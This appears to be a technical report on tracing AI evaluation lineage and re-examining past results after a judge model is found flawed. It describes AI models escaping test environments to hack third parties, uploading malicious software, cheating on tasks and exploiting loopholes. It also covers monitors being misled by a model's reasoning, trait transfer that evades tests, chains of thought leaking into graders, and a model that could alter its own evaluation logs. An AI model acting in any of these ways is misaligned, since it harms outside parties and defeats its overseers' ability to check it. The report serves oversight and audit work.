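If the grader's flaw could have reached a later model through training, the developer needs to test that model for the flaw both when it answers and when it grades. A model that learned to make overconfident claims may not reward them when it grades, and the reverse is also possible. People, or a judge from outside the affected line of models, should check the results.

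The tests should include the conditions used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with an instruction that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. Qwen mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the test used Qwen's usual instruction. A developer that tested only the usual instruction would have wrongly cleared the model.

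The best comparison is a model trained the same way but without the flaw. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, the student's rate of destructive first choices was 34.3 percentage points higher than the original model's. But a control student, whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. The teacher's habit therefore accounted for 28.6 points of the increase. The remaining 5.7 points came from training on short plans, which made students act more hastily.

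Training a second copy of a large model may cost too much. A developer could instead train several small models with the flawed grader and several with a corrected one. This would help establish whether the grader can pass on the flaw, but not whether the large model acquired it. The three students in Dang and colleagues' main experiment had rates from 8.8% to 59.8%, even though they were all the same size.

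The large model therefore needs its own test, with enough tasks to detect a difference that matters. If an unaffected model makes a particular mistake on 1.2% of tasks, a developer would need about 1,900 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2.4%, using the usual 5% significance threshold. With 100 tasks, the developer would expect only one or two of these mistakes from the unaffected model and two or three from the affected one.

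These tests require the developer to know what flaw to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method for detecting and blocking subliminal transfer when the trait is unknown. Its experiments used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. That assumption might not hold if someone had tampered with a judge so that it misgraded only certain inputs.

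## What an evaluation record must contain

A flawed model can affect a result by grading the outputs, drafting the rubric, editing the scoring code or helping to train another judge. To find the affected results, a developer needs a lineage record, which lists the model versions, data, rubrics and code that produced each one. The record has much the same purpose as the chain of calibrations behind a laboratory measurement, but it has to cover more kinds of link.

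### The lineage graph

A lineage record is easiest to search as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. The nodes are model versions, rubrics, test items, code, raw outputs, scores and decisions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helped produce the second, and each arrow has a label such as "generated", "edited", "graded", "filtered" or "trained on".

Suppose a developer learns in July that Judge A overlooks some violations. In March, Judge A drafted a rubric, a member of staff edited it, and Judge A used the final version to grade transcripts from Model X. In April, an unrelated model, Judge B, used the same rubric to grade Model Y. The developer also used Judge A's March verdicts to filter training data for Judge C, which graded Model Z in June with a different rubric. People wrote all the test items. The graph contains these paths:

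- Judge A → draft rubric → final rubric
- Judge A, final rubric and March transcripts → March verdicts → March score → release of Model X
- Judge B, final rubric and April transcripts → April verdicts → April score → release of Model Y
- March verdicts → filtered training data → Judge C
- Judge C, June rubric and June transcripts → June verdicts → June score → release of Model Z

A forward search starts at the flawed node, follows every arrow that leaves it and lists the nodes at the other end. It then repeats this for each newly listed node until it finds no more.

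| Round | New nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Draft rubric, March verdicts |
| 2 | Final rubric, March score, filtered training data |
| 3 | April verdicts, release of Model X, Judge C |
| 4 | April score, June verdicts |
| 5 | Release of Model Y, June score |
| 6 | Release of Model Z |

The search finds 13 nodes, including all three releases. A lookup of evaluations that used Judge A as the judge would have found only the March one. The transcripts are not on the list because Judge A had no part in producing them, so a sound judge can grade them again. The flaw could have affected any node on the list, but being listed doesn't prove that it did.

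A missing arrow is dangerous because it produces no error message. If nobody had recorded that the March verdicts were used to filter the training data, the search would have listed eight nodes, and the release of Model Z would have looked unaffected.

Every edit must also create a new node. If Judge A edits version 3 of the scoring code, the result is version 4, and the search does not list scores from version 3. If the record had a single node called "scoring code", the search would list every score the code had ever produced.

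### The W3C PROV vocabulary

Developers don't have to invent a format for the graph. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a rubric, a transcript or a score.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a grading run.
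- An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

In PROV, the March grading run would be an activity that "used" the transcripts and the final rubric. The relation "wasAssociatedWith" links the run to Judge A, and "wasGeneratedBy" links the verdicts to the run. Because the run is a separate node, the developer can store its settings and its start and end times there.

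PROV's relations point from a result back to its origins, so a forward search has to follow them in reverse. The search also has to include agents. A model can be both an entity, because a training run produced its weights, and an agent, because it grades. If the record lists Judge A only as the agent of the grading run, a search limited to entities and activities will miss everything Judge A graded.

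The standard has no terms for "graded" or "filtered". A developer has to define these itself and use them consistently.

### The minimum fields

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends keeping full logs of both the model under test and the judge. Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, prompt templates, settings and commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. A developer that may later have to conduct a look-back needs additional fields.

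| Field | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every model involved | Finding results from the flawed version and leaving out the rest |
| Prompts and settings | Repeating the grading under the same conditions |
| Rubric and code versions | Finding evaluations by other judges that shared a flawed part |
| Author of each test item | Removing or checking the items a flawed model wrote |
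| Human edits | Seeing what a person changed and what the model's draft left out |
| Raw outputs | Grading again without running the tested model |
| Time stamps | Separating results from before and after the flaw began |
| Decision supported | Working out whether the error was material and whom to notify |

A model's everyday name is not enough to identify the version. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that different sources call "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The provider matters too, because two companies can get different results from the same model if they run it with different settings or compress it differently.

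The software that runs a test can greatly affect the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database for evaluation results. In one of its examples, LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Without a record of the program, someone might attribute the difference to a flawed judge or a change in the model.

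Raw outputs can reveal faults that don't show up in scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty, and each had scored zero. In the new run, Pythia gave answers, most of them wrong. Someone with only the official score would have concluded that Pythia could not do the task, when it had produced no answers in that run. On another benchmark, both runs followed the same recipe but used different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the source data.

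People can also use stored transcripts to correct a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured in the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and METR discounted those in which the model had exploited a loophole.

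A test item may need a separate author field for each of its parts. In an automated audit, people and an investigator model both contribute text, so the record needs to name the author of each message.

When a person edits a model's draft, the developer should save both the draft and the final version so that anyone can compare them. A note that a person reviewed it is too vague, because the editor may have improved a rubric's wording without noticing that the model left out a criterion.

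An evaluation record must include the time the evaluation ran. The Every Eval Ever format requires the time the record was created, but the time of the evaluation is optional. If a faulty code change took effect on 3 March and someone added an old result to the database in June, only the time of the evaluation would show whether the result came before the fault.

The decision field should include the threshold as well as the outcome, for example "released because the violation rate was 3%, below the limit of 5%". The developer can then recalculate the rate and see whether the decision would change. If staff based the decision on an overall impression of many results, they should at least list those results.

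### Protecting the record

These fields are useful only if nobody has changed them. Like the Colorado DNA analyst, a coding model that repairs evaluation software may have permission to change the records that others use to check its work. It could alter them deliberately, or carelessly delete some to free up disk space.

The basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. Every Eval Ever can store a hash for each file of detailed results, which will reveal accidental damage. But someone who can edit both the file and the stored hash can replace the hash with one that matches the edited file.

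Digital signatures make that harder. A logging service signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A model that can edit the log but can't use the secret key has no way to sign an altered entry. It could still delete an entry together with its signature, so the log should also link its entries in a chain. If *H* is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is

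*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each hash depends on the one before, so altering or deleting entry 40 changes every hash from that point on. A model with full write access could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. To catch this, the developer regularly sends the latest hash to someone the model can't reach, such as an outside auditor. The recalculated chain will not match the auditor's copy. If the developer sends a hash every hour, anyone rewriting an entry has at most an hour after it is logged to do so undetected.

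The logging service and its signing key have to be on a system the model can't write to. The service should add the time stamps itself and copy each request and response as it passes through. A signature shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the service signed it, so if the model writes its own account of what it did, a false account will still get a valid signature. Actions that don't pass through the service leave no entry.

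People still need a way to correct honest mistakes. Under the rules Batzner and colleagues propose for their database, nobody edits or deletes a result after the maintainers accept it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old record then links to the new one. If a result came from faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason. Anyone who used the old figure can then see what it was and why it changed. In a strictly append-only log, the retraction would be a new entry instead of a mark on the old one.

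### What existing formats record

Several organisations have published formats or checklists for describing evaluations, but to address other problems, such as irreproducible scores or evaluators with undisclosed interests. The table compares five of these formats and checklists on the information needed to trace a flawed model.

| Format | Model that graded the outputs | Versions of the rubric, items and code | Whether a model wrote or edited them |
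|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Yes, if the source log names it | Judge's prompt, source of the test items, evaluation program and its version | No top-level field |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes, if the source names it | Mostly what Every Eval Ever provides | No top-level field in the run data |
| International Network guidance | Yes, in the judge logs | Evaluation version, commit hash, scoring settings | Not on the list |
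| Audit Cards | No specific question | Version of the tested system, evaluation method | No specific question |
| OpenAI's recommendations | Not on the list | General description of tasks and software | Not on the list |

Every Eval Ever has the most detailed format for individual results. If the log from the evaluation program names the judge and includes its prompt, the database keeps both. A contributor could add the rubric's author under "additional details", but a search program could not rely on it being there. In the earlier example, searching the database for Judge A would find the March evaluation. It would find the April one only if somebody remembered that Judge A had drafted the rubric and searched for the rubric's text. It would miss the June evaluation.

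Evaluation Cards present the same data for readers, alongside descriptions of the benchmarks. An AI model writes those descriptions from papers and online repositories, and an automated system then checks them for factual consistency. The lineage graph should also include the model that writes the descriptions, because a flaw in that model could mislead the people deciding which results to trust.

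The International Network comes closest to what a look-back requires. It recommends that evaluators document every change to a prompt or rubric, the reason for it, and its effect on results, leaving out only the change's author. For code, the commit hash leads to a history that normally names the author. But if an engineer submits a model's work under their own name, the history may not mention the model.

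The guidance is mainly for evaluators running existing tests of what models can do. It does not cover building new tests, or tests of how a model tends to behave, such as Anthropic's behavioural audit. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, that sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026.

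*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that mainly covers the circumstances of an evaluation, including the evaluators' expertise, their access to the model, how they were paid and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also state what later changes or discoveries would make the evaluation obsolete. This would be useful in a look-back, because an evaluator could list a serious flaw in the judge. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included such criteria.

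The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises its rules on employment, ownership, family ties and funding. For example, the AEF-1 checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company whose model they are evaluating, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. These rules concern people and money, so an evaluator could satisfy the conditions on employment and control while using one Claude model to grade another.

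The simplest improvement to any of these formats would be a field naming the author of each rubric, test item and code change, including the exact version if the author is a model. With that field, Anthropic could have produced the list missing from its disclosure about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Cost, uptake and confidentiality

Adding fields doesn't ensure that anyone fills them in. Reuel and colleagues grouped about 102,000 published results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Both the developer and an outside group had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside groups reported 16.6% of the basic settings for these pairs, and the developers reported none.

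These figures describe public reports, and a developer may keep much better records internally. But outsiders can't tell whether those records exist or use them to trace a flaw.

The gaps exist partly because keeping records takes work. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists are tiring to fill in, duplicate work that teams have already done, and have rarely caught on. Staufer and colleagues add that the burden is heaviest for small organisations and urgent evaluations. Software can record model versions, settings, time stamps and outputs automatically. If each of 4,100 audit transcripts takes up two megabytes, storing all of them takes about eight gigabytes and costs less than a dollar a month. People mainly need to enter who wrote the rubric and what decision the result supported.

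Suppose filling in the record takes ten minutes per evaluation and a developer runs 500 evaluations a year, which comes to about 83 hours. The developer then discovers a flaw in a model that drafted 40 of the rubrics. Without a record of which 40, it has to check all 500 evaluations. At eight hours each, the 460 unnecessary checks take 3,680 hours. On these figures, keeping the record saves time on average if the chance of such a discovery is more than about 2% a year. It would save less if staff filled in the fields carelessly, or if they could rule out most of the evaluations from memory.

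Rerunning an evaluation is sometimes cheaper than documenting it well. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices, or less than a dollar each, assuming each consists of 1,000 short questions. Tests in which a model uses tools over many steps cost far more. On one such benchmark, CocoaBench, a single evaluation cost $111 to $342, depending on the model and the software around it. A rerun also requires the original prompts and settings, and the model may no longer be available.

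Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding evaluation records than for not keeping them. Published test items can end up in training data, and transcripts may contain private information or dangerous instructions. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, and OpenAI makes its reporting recommendations subject to security and confidentiality.

A developer can keep the full record private and publish only its hashes. If a dispute arises, the developer can show the relevant files to an auditor, who recalculates the hashes to check that nobody has changed the files since. Short or predictable entries need a random string added before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could guess the text and confirm the guess against the published hash. The developer can also delete a sensitive transcript without breaking the chain, since the log contains only its hash, but nobody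 can then grade that transcript again.

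## Which past results become suspect

Good records let a developer find every result that depended on a particular model. But the developer first has to decide what the flaw is and which versions had it. A mistake at this stage can leave results out of the suspect set, the past results that the flaw could have affected.

### Drawing the suspect set

The developer starts by stating the flaw precisely enough that a test could disprove it. For example, the claim might be that the February version of Judge A passes transcripts in which a model acts without the required approval, if the action comes after the first 50,000 tokens. The developer can test this by planting the same unapproved action before that point in some transcripts and after it in others. If the claim is right, results from transcripts shorter than 50,000 tokens can stay out of the suspect set.

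A precise claim about a flaw can also be too narrow, because people tend to describe a flaw by the first example they saw. Judge A might also miss unapproved actions in short Spanish transcripts. The developer should test cases just outside the claim and widen the claim until the judge performs normally on cases outside it. Until then, everything that version of the judge graded is suspect.

The next step is to find the last known good point. A laboratory usually has to rely on the date of an earlier check, but an AI developer can rerun stored versions of a judge, prompt or program, using a test written after the flaw was discovered. If there are 65 saved versions of the scoring code, and the first is sound and the latest is faulty, any of the 64 later versions could have introduced the fault. With a method programmers call bisection, each test of a middle version rules out half of the remaining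 candidates, so six tests are enough to find the faulty change.

Bisection works only if the fault stayed in the code once it appeared and every test gives the right answer. A flawed judge may err only some of the time. If it errs on 20% of the relevant transcripts, a test with one transcript will miss the flaw 80% of the time, and a test needs 14 transcripts to have a 95% chance of detecting it. When a faulty version passes by luck, the flaw seems to have started later than it did, and affected results look safe. The developer should check several versions from before the apparent starting point.

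A good result from an old test marks a last known good point only if that test could have detected the flaw. A food factory's scale that was calibrated with a wrong weight will pass every morning check that uses the same weight. If the judge's provider has withdrawn the old version, so that it can't be retested, people can re-grade samples of its stored verdicts from different months. If the flaw may be deliberate, even a fresh test is weak evidence, because the model may recognise the test. It is then safest to assume the flaw has been there since the model was first used.

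The developer starts at the first faulty version, searches forward through the lineage records, and lists every result that depended on that version. The developer should remove a result from the list only for a stated reason, such as that it predates the fault. Human review is a good reason only if the reviewer could have noticed this particular flaw.

Results of unknown lineage belong on the suspect list too. Suppose a developer has run 500 evaluations. The records link 40 of them to the flawed judge and rule it out for 380, but are incomplete for the other 80. The list should then contain 120 results. If the judge was involved in the 80 as often as in the rest, it affected about eight of them, but nobody knows which eight. The number could easily be higher, because a team in a hurry may keep poor records and also leave more of the work to a model. Server logs or invoices that show which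 models were running on a given day may clear some of the 80 with little effort.

### Matching the remedy to the flaw

How much work a suspect result needs depends on what the flawed model did.

| Role of the flawed model | What is usually still sound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Graded the outputs | Test items, rubric and stored outputs | Grade the stored outputs again with a sound judge |
| Wrote or edited the rubric | Test items and stored outputs | Rewrite the rubric, then grade the stored outputs again |
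| Wrote test items or played the user | Items and conversations it had no part in | Replace the items and run the tested models again |
| Wrote or edited the scoring code | Test items and rubric | Repair the code and usually run the tested models again |
| Helped train a later model | Measurements of other models by sound judges | Evaluate the later model afresh, then review anything it graded |

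If the only fault in the test items is a wrong answer key, the developer can correct the key and rescore the stored answers. If the bug is in the code that averages scores, recalculating the averages is enough. But code that cut off answers or changed the time limit also changed what the models produced, so the developer has to run the models again. A rerun is also necessary if a judge's verdicts affected the session itself, for example because the session stopped as soon as the judge flagged something.

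When a compromised model had several roles in one evaluation, the developer should fix the earliest affected stage first. Replacing test items leads to new outputs that need grading, so re-grading the old outputs first would be wasted work.

In the earlier example, Judge A drafted a rubric and used it to grade Model X, and Judge B used the same rubric to grade Model Y. The developer has to rewrite the rubric and have a sound judge re-grade both sets of transcripts. Judge B can do this if nothing else is wrong with it. Judge C, which graded Model Z, was trained on data filtered using Judge A's verdicts. The developer should test Judge C for the flaw before re-grading Model Z's transcripts. If Judge C passes a test that could have revealed the flaw, Model Z's score can stand.

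### Anthropic's search for internet access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large review of past runs that shows how this kind of search can go wrong. Anthropic searched for evaluation runs in which its models had reached the internet, and OpenAI searched for training runs in which a model's reasoning had been graded. Neither review concerned a compromised judge.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations and stopped running them. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

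That scope depended on knowing which runs could have had internet access. But the incidents had happened because Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environments, wrongly thought the environments were sealed. In its September account, Anthropic explains that it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access.

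Anthropic could not have detected the omission from the figure of 141,006 alone. It would have needed a separate count, such as the number of evaluation jobs its computers had started, to compare with the number of transcripts in the search. Outsiders had noticed that the scope of the search was unclear. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter which dates, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

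The transcripts that the first search had missed contained another incident, from January. The earliest incidents in the July account were from April, so this moved the known start of the problem back three months. A developer that had assumed the problem began in April and looked no further back would have cleared the January run without examining it.

The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as the first search. They included everything from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This criterion was better because it depended on what had happened in each run and much less on what staff thought the environment allowed. Claude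 then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from environments built by the same company, and Anthropic already knew about them, so the result is weaker evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents. Planting artificial incidents of several kinds among the transcripts would have been a harder test. The search also misses any incident that either of its two stages misses. If the first stage catches 90% of incidents and the second catches 80% of those it receives, the search as a whole catches 72%.

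Anthropic was looking for harm to other organisations. A developer checking whether its scores were still valid would instead need to list every run with unintended internet access, including those in which the model attacked nobody. A model that can search the web may find help with a problem it was supposed to solve alone. This counts as a fault in the test items under the table above, and the remedy is to rerun the models in a sealed environment.

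The look-back also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

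Sealing the environment would have been enough if it alone had been at fault, but if the models were also reckless, earlier alignment tests missed something. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Clean results from those audits are still valid for the situations they covered, but they are weaker evidence about this one.

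A flaw at a supplier can affect several companies, so other evaluators also had reason to search. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's first scan is a good reason to wait for that update before drawing a conclusion.

### OpenAI's graded reasoning

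The second review of past results concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. If a grader sees it during training, the model may earn higher scores by leaving out incriminating thoughts, which would make the monitoring less useful. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought.

OpenAI built a system to detect such grading automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that the policy had failed. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. Before the discovery, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. The policy and the lack of known failures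 had looked like good evidence that OpenAI had avoided it, because nobody had yet run the scan.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how OpenAI tested for harm. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions did, so seeing the reasoning had no detectable effect. OpenAI also measured how well monitors can read a model's intentions from its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unchanged, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

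Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely. It estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the discovery caused about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is about small effects the tests could have missed. For example, two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time even when neither sees the reasoning, which would hide a 1% effect caused by seeing it.

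Redwood describes how a rare effect could still matter. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a hidden wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered its score each time, this would affect about 15 episodes in every million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitoring score would stay the same. Whether so few episodes are enough to teach this depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

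Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed this kind of evidence at roughly 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects the model's reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be that OpenAI missed a warning about the model's goals. Later models could also inherit the problem, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. OpenAI did not grade GPT-5.5's reasoning during training, but that alone does not rule out an inherited effect.

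Anthropic has exposed models' reasoning to graders during training more than once, and finding one cause did not show that its other training runs were unaffected. It found a technical error that had exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of training episodes. It later found a separate error that had affected about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and some for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic has since estimated that at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also leaked reasoning into the reward.

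Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of all grader inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one in the sample is more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a stored episode and checking whether the reward changes. A program can repeat this test on every old episode the developer has kept.

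### Related models as reviewers

Anthropic almost had to use a model for most of the reading, because 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 75 working years. A model can also reread them all when investigators change the question, which they are likely to do once they understand the flaw better. And a developer can run its own model without sending confidential transcripts to another company.

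A related model may miss the same violations as the model it is checking. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations, and a second model reviews all the transcripts. If the reviewer misses 20% of the violations the judge missed, 2% of all violations remain undetected. If it misses 80% of them because it makes most of the same mistakes as the judge, 8% remain undetected, even though it reviewed every transcript.

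A reviewer model can also be misled by what the other model wrote. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

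Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, an internal research model eventually described in its reasoning the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged that description but not the actions themselves, so a reviewer that saw only the actions would probably have missed the incident. It is safer to run the review both with and without the reasoning, and to have a person read any transcript that either version flags.

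In another review, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 monitor about 1,600 transcripts from AI research agents, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that this was most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its visible reasoning. If training had taught a model to leave such thoughts out, the same low count would be much less reassuring.

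People also need to read some of the transcripts that the reviewer passed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that followed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, when a setting turned off filters and logging for contractors helping to train its models. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a reasonable check on Sonnet 5's flags, but estimating how much it missed would require reading a sample of the ordinary conversations it did not flag.

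An outside investigator reduces dependence on one company's models and choice of scope. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. METR can therefore check both whether the search covered the right transcripts and whether Claude read them correctly.

### Invalid until cleared, or valid until shown affected?

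Checking suspect results takes time. In the meantime, the developer must either set them aside until someone clears them or keep relying on them until someone shows that the flaw affected them.

The US rule for clinical laboratories is close to the first policy, since laboratories must evaluate every patient result back to the last acceptable run. One reason to apply it to AI is that the developer holds the records. Outsiders usually can't show that a flaw affected a particular result, so if they bear the burden of proof, most suspect results will stand however bad they are. A developer that kept no records would even be better off than one that kept good ones. Reporting duties can have a similar weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that these duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's search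 shows how expensive it can be to find out.

The main argument for the second policy is that most suspect results are probably right. The factory with the faulty balance made the correct decision about more than 95% of its packages. Setting aside every result could also remove the evidence that led a developer to restrict a dangerous model. And if admitting one flaw voids a year of results, developers have a reason not to look for flaws, or not to publish what they find. Redwood has praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing their training errors, which outsiders could not otherwise have examined.

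Redwood Research considered three ways of treating the gaps in OpenAI's evidence, and its verdict changed with each. If readers assume that the missing facts support OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims that OpenAI did not back with evidence, the case is somewhat weaker. If they assume that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure them, Redwood says the case is not convincing at all. Asking for the missing facts helped more than making assumptions about them, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

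Whether to keep using a past result or set it aside depends partly on how much a mistake would cost. Let *w* be the probability that the flaw led to a wrong decision, *L* the loss from relying on a wrong decision, and *D* the cost of setting the result aside until someone has checked it. Setting it aside is better if *w* is greater than *D*/*L*. If a delay would cost $2 million and releasing an unsafe model would cost $100 million, the developer should set the result aside when *w* is above 2%. For a comparison of two writing styles, where a delay costs $1,000 and a mistake costs $2,000, the developer can keep using the result if *w* is below 50%.

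The developer should therefore usually treat results that support a claim of safety as invalid until they are cleared. If it has kept the transcripts, re-grading them may take only a day or two, which makes *D* small and strengthens the case for doing this. If a judge misses violations but rarely flags false ones, its finding that a model often breaks the rules is still a good warning, and the true rate is probably higher. The developer should keep acting on that finding but set aside the same judge's reassuring results.

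A developer can sometimes keep a decision after setting aside a result that supported it, because other evidence may be enough. But it should say how much confidence it has lost. After finding a gap in its safeguards for contractors, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from the "very low" in its original report to "low", even though its review had found no clear misuse.

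## How much must be re-evaluated

A suspect result may need little or no regrading. Sometimes the developer can show from existing figures that the flaw could not have changed the decision. Otherwise, people can usually regrade a sample, and its size depends mainly on how close the result was to the limit.

### Would the decision change?

To test whether an error is material, the developer assumes the largest plausible error and checks whether the decision would change.

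In the running example, a judge flagged 30 of a model's 1,000 responses, and the developer releases the model only if fewer than 50 responses (5%) are violations. People recheck the 30 flagged responses and confirm 20 violations, so the release was wrong only if the judge missed at least 30 others. It would then have caught 20 of at least 50 violations, a sensitivity of 40% or less. If good evidence shows that the judge catches at least 60% of violations in this kind of response, the total is probably no more than about 33, and the release decision stands without further work. If its sensitivity could be as low as 30%, the total could be about 67, and people need to check the unflagged responses.

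The developer can also do this test without rechecking the flags, by moving the pass mark. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit *a* on the true violation rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports:

*a*′ = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *a*

If the judge's specificity is 0.99, a 5% limit on the true rate corresponds to a reported rate of 5.45% when the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, but 2.95% when it is 0.40. A reported rate of 3% therefore passes in the first case and narrowly fails in the second.

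For a ranking, the worst case is a judge that errs in opposite directions on the two models. Suppose people confirm 20 violations by Model A and 50 by Model B, each in 1,000 responses. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.5 and 0.9 for each model, A has at most about 40 violations and B has at least about 56, so A is the safer model. If the judge's sensitivity for A could be as low as 0.35, A might have about 57 violations, and the ranking is in doubt.

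The developer often knows only the judge's rate of agreement with people, *g*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that such a judge can raise or lower a model's score by as much as 1 − *g*. A ranking of two models is therefore certain to be right only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − *g*), which is six percentage points at 97% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99% for every model compared.

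Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking is exactly reversed. The test consists of yes-or-no questions, the judge's answers serve as the key, and every model is right whenever the judge is. Each additional question that a better model gets right is then one the judge got wrong, so the model's correct answer is marked wrong. Real judges are rarely this bad, but the risk is greatest when an old judge grades newer, stronger models.

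### Sampling the unflagged responses

If the error could be material, people grade a random sample of the 970 responses the judge passed. They need to rule out 30 or more missed violations.

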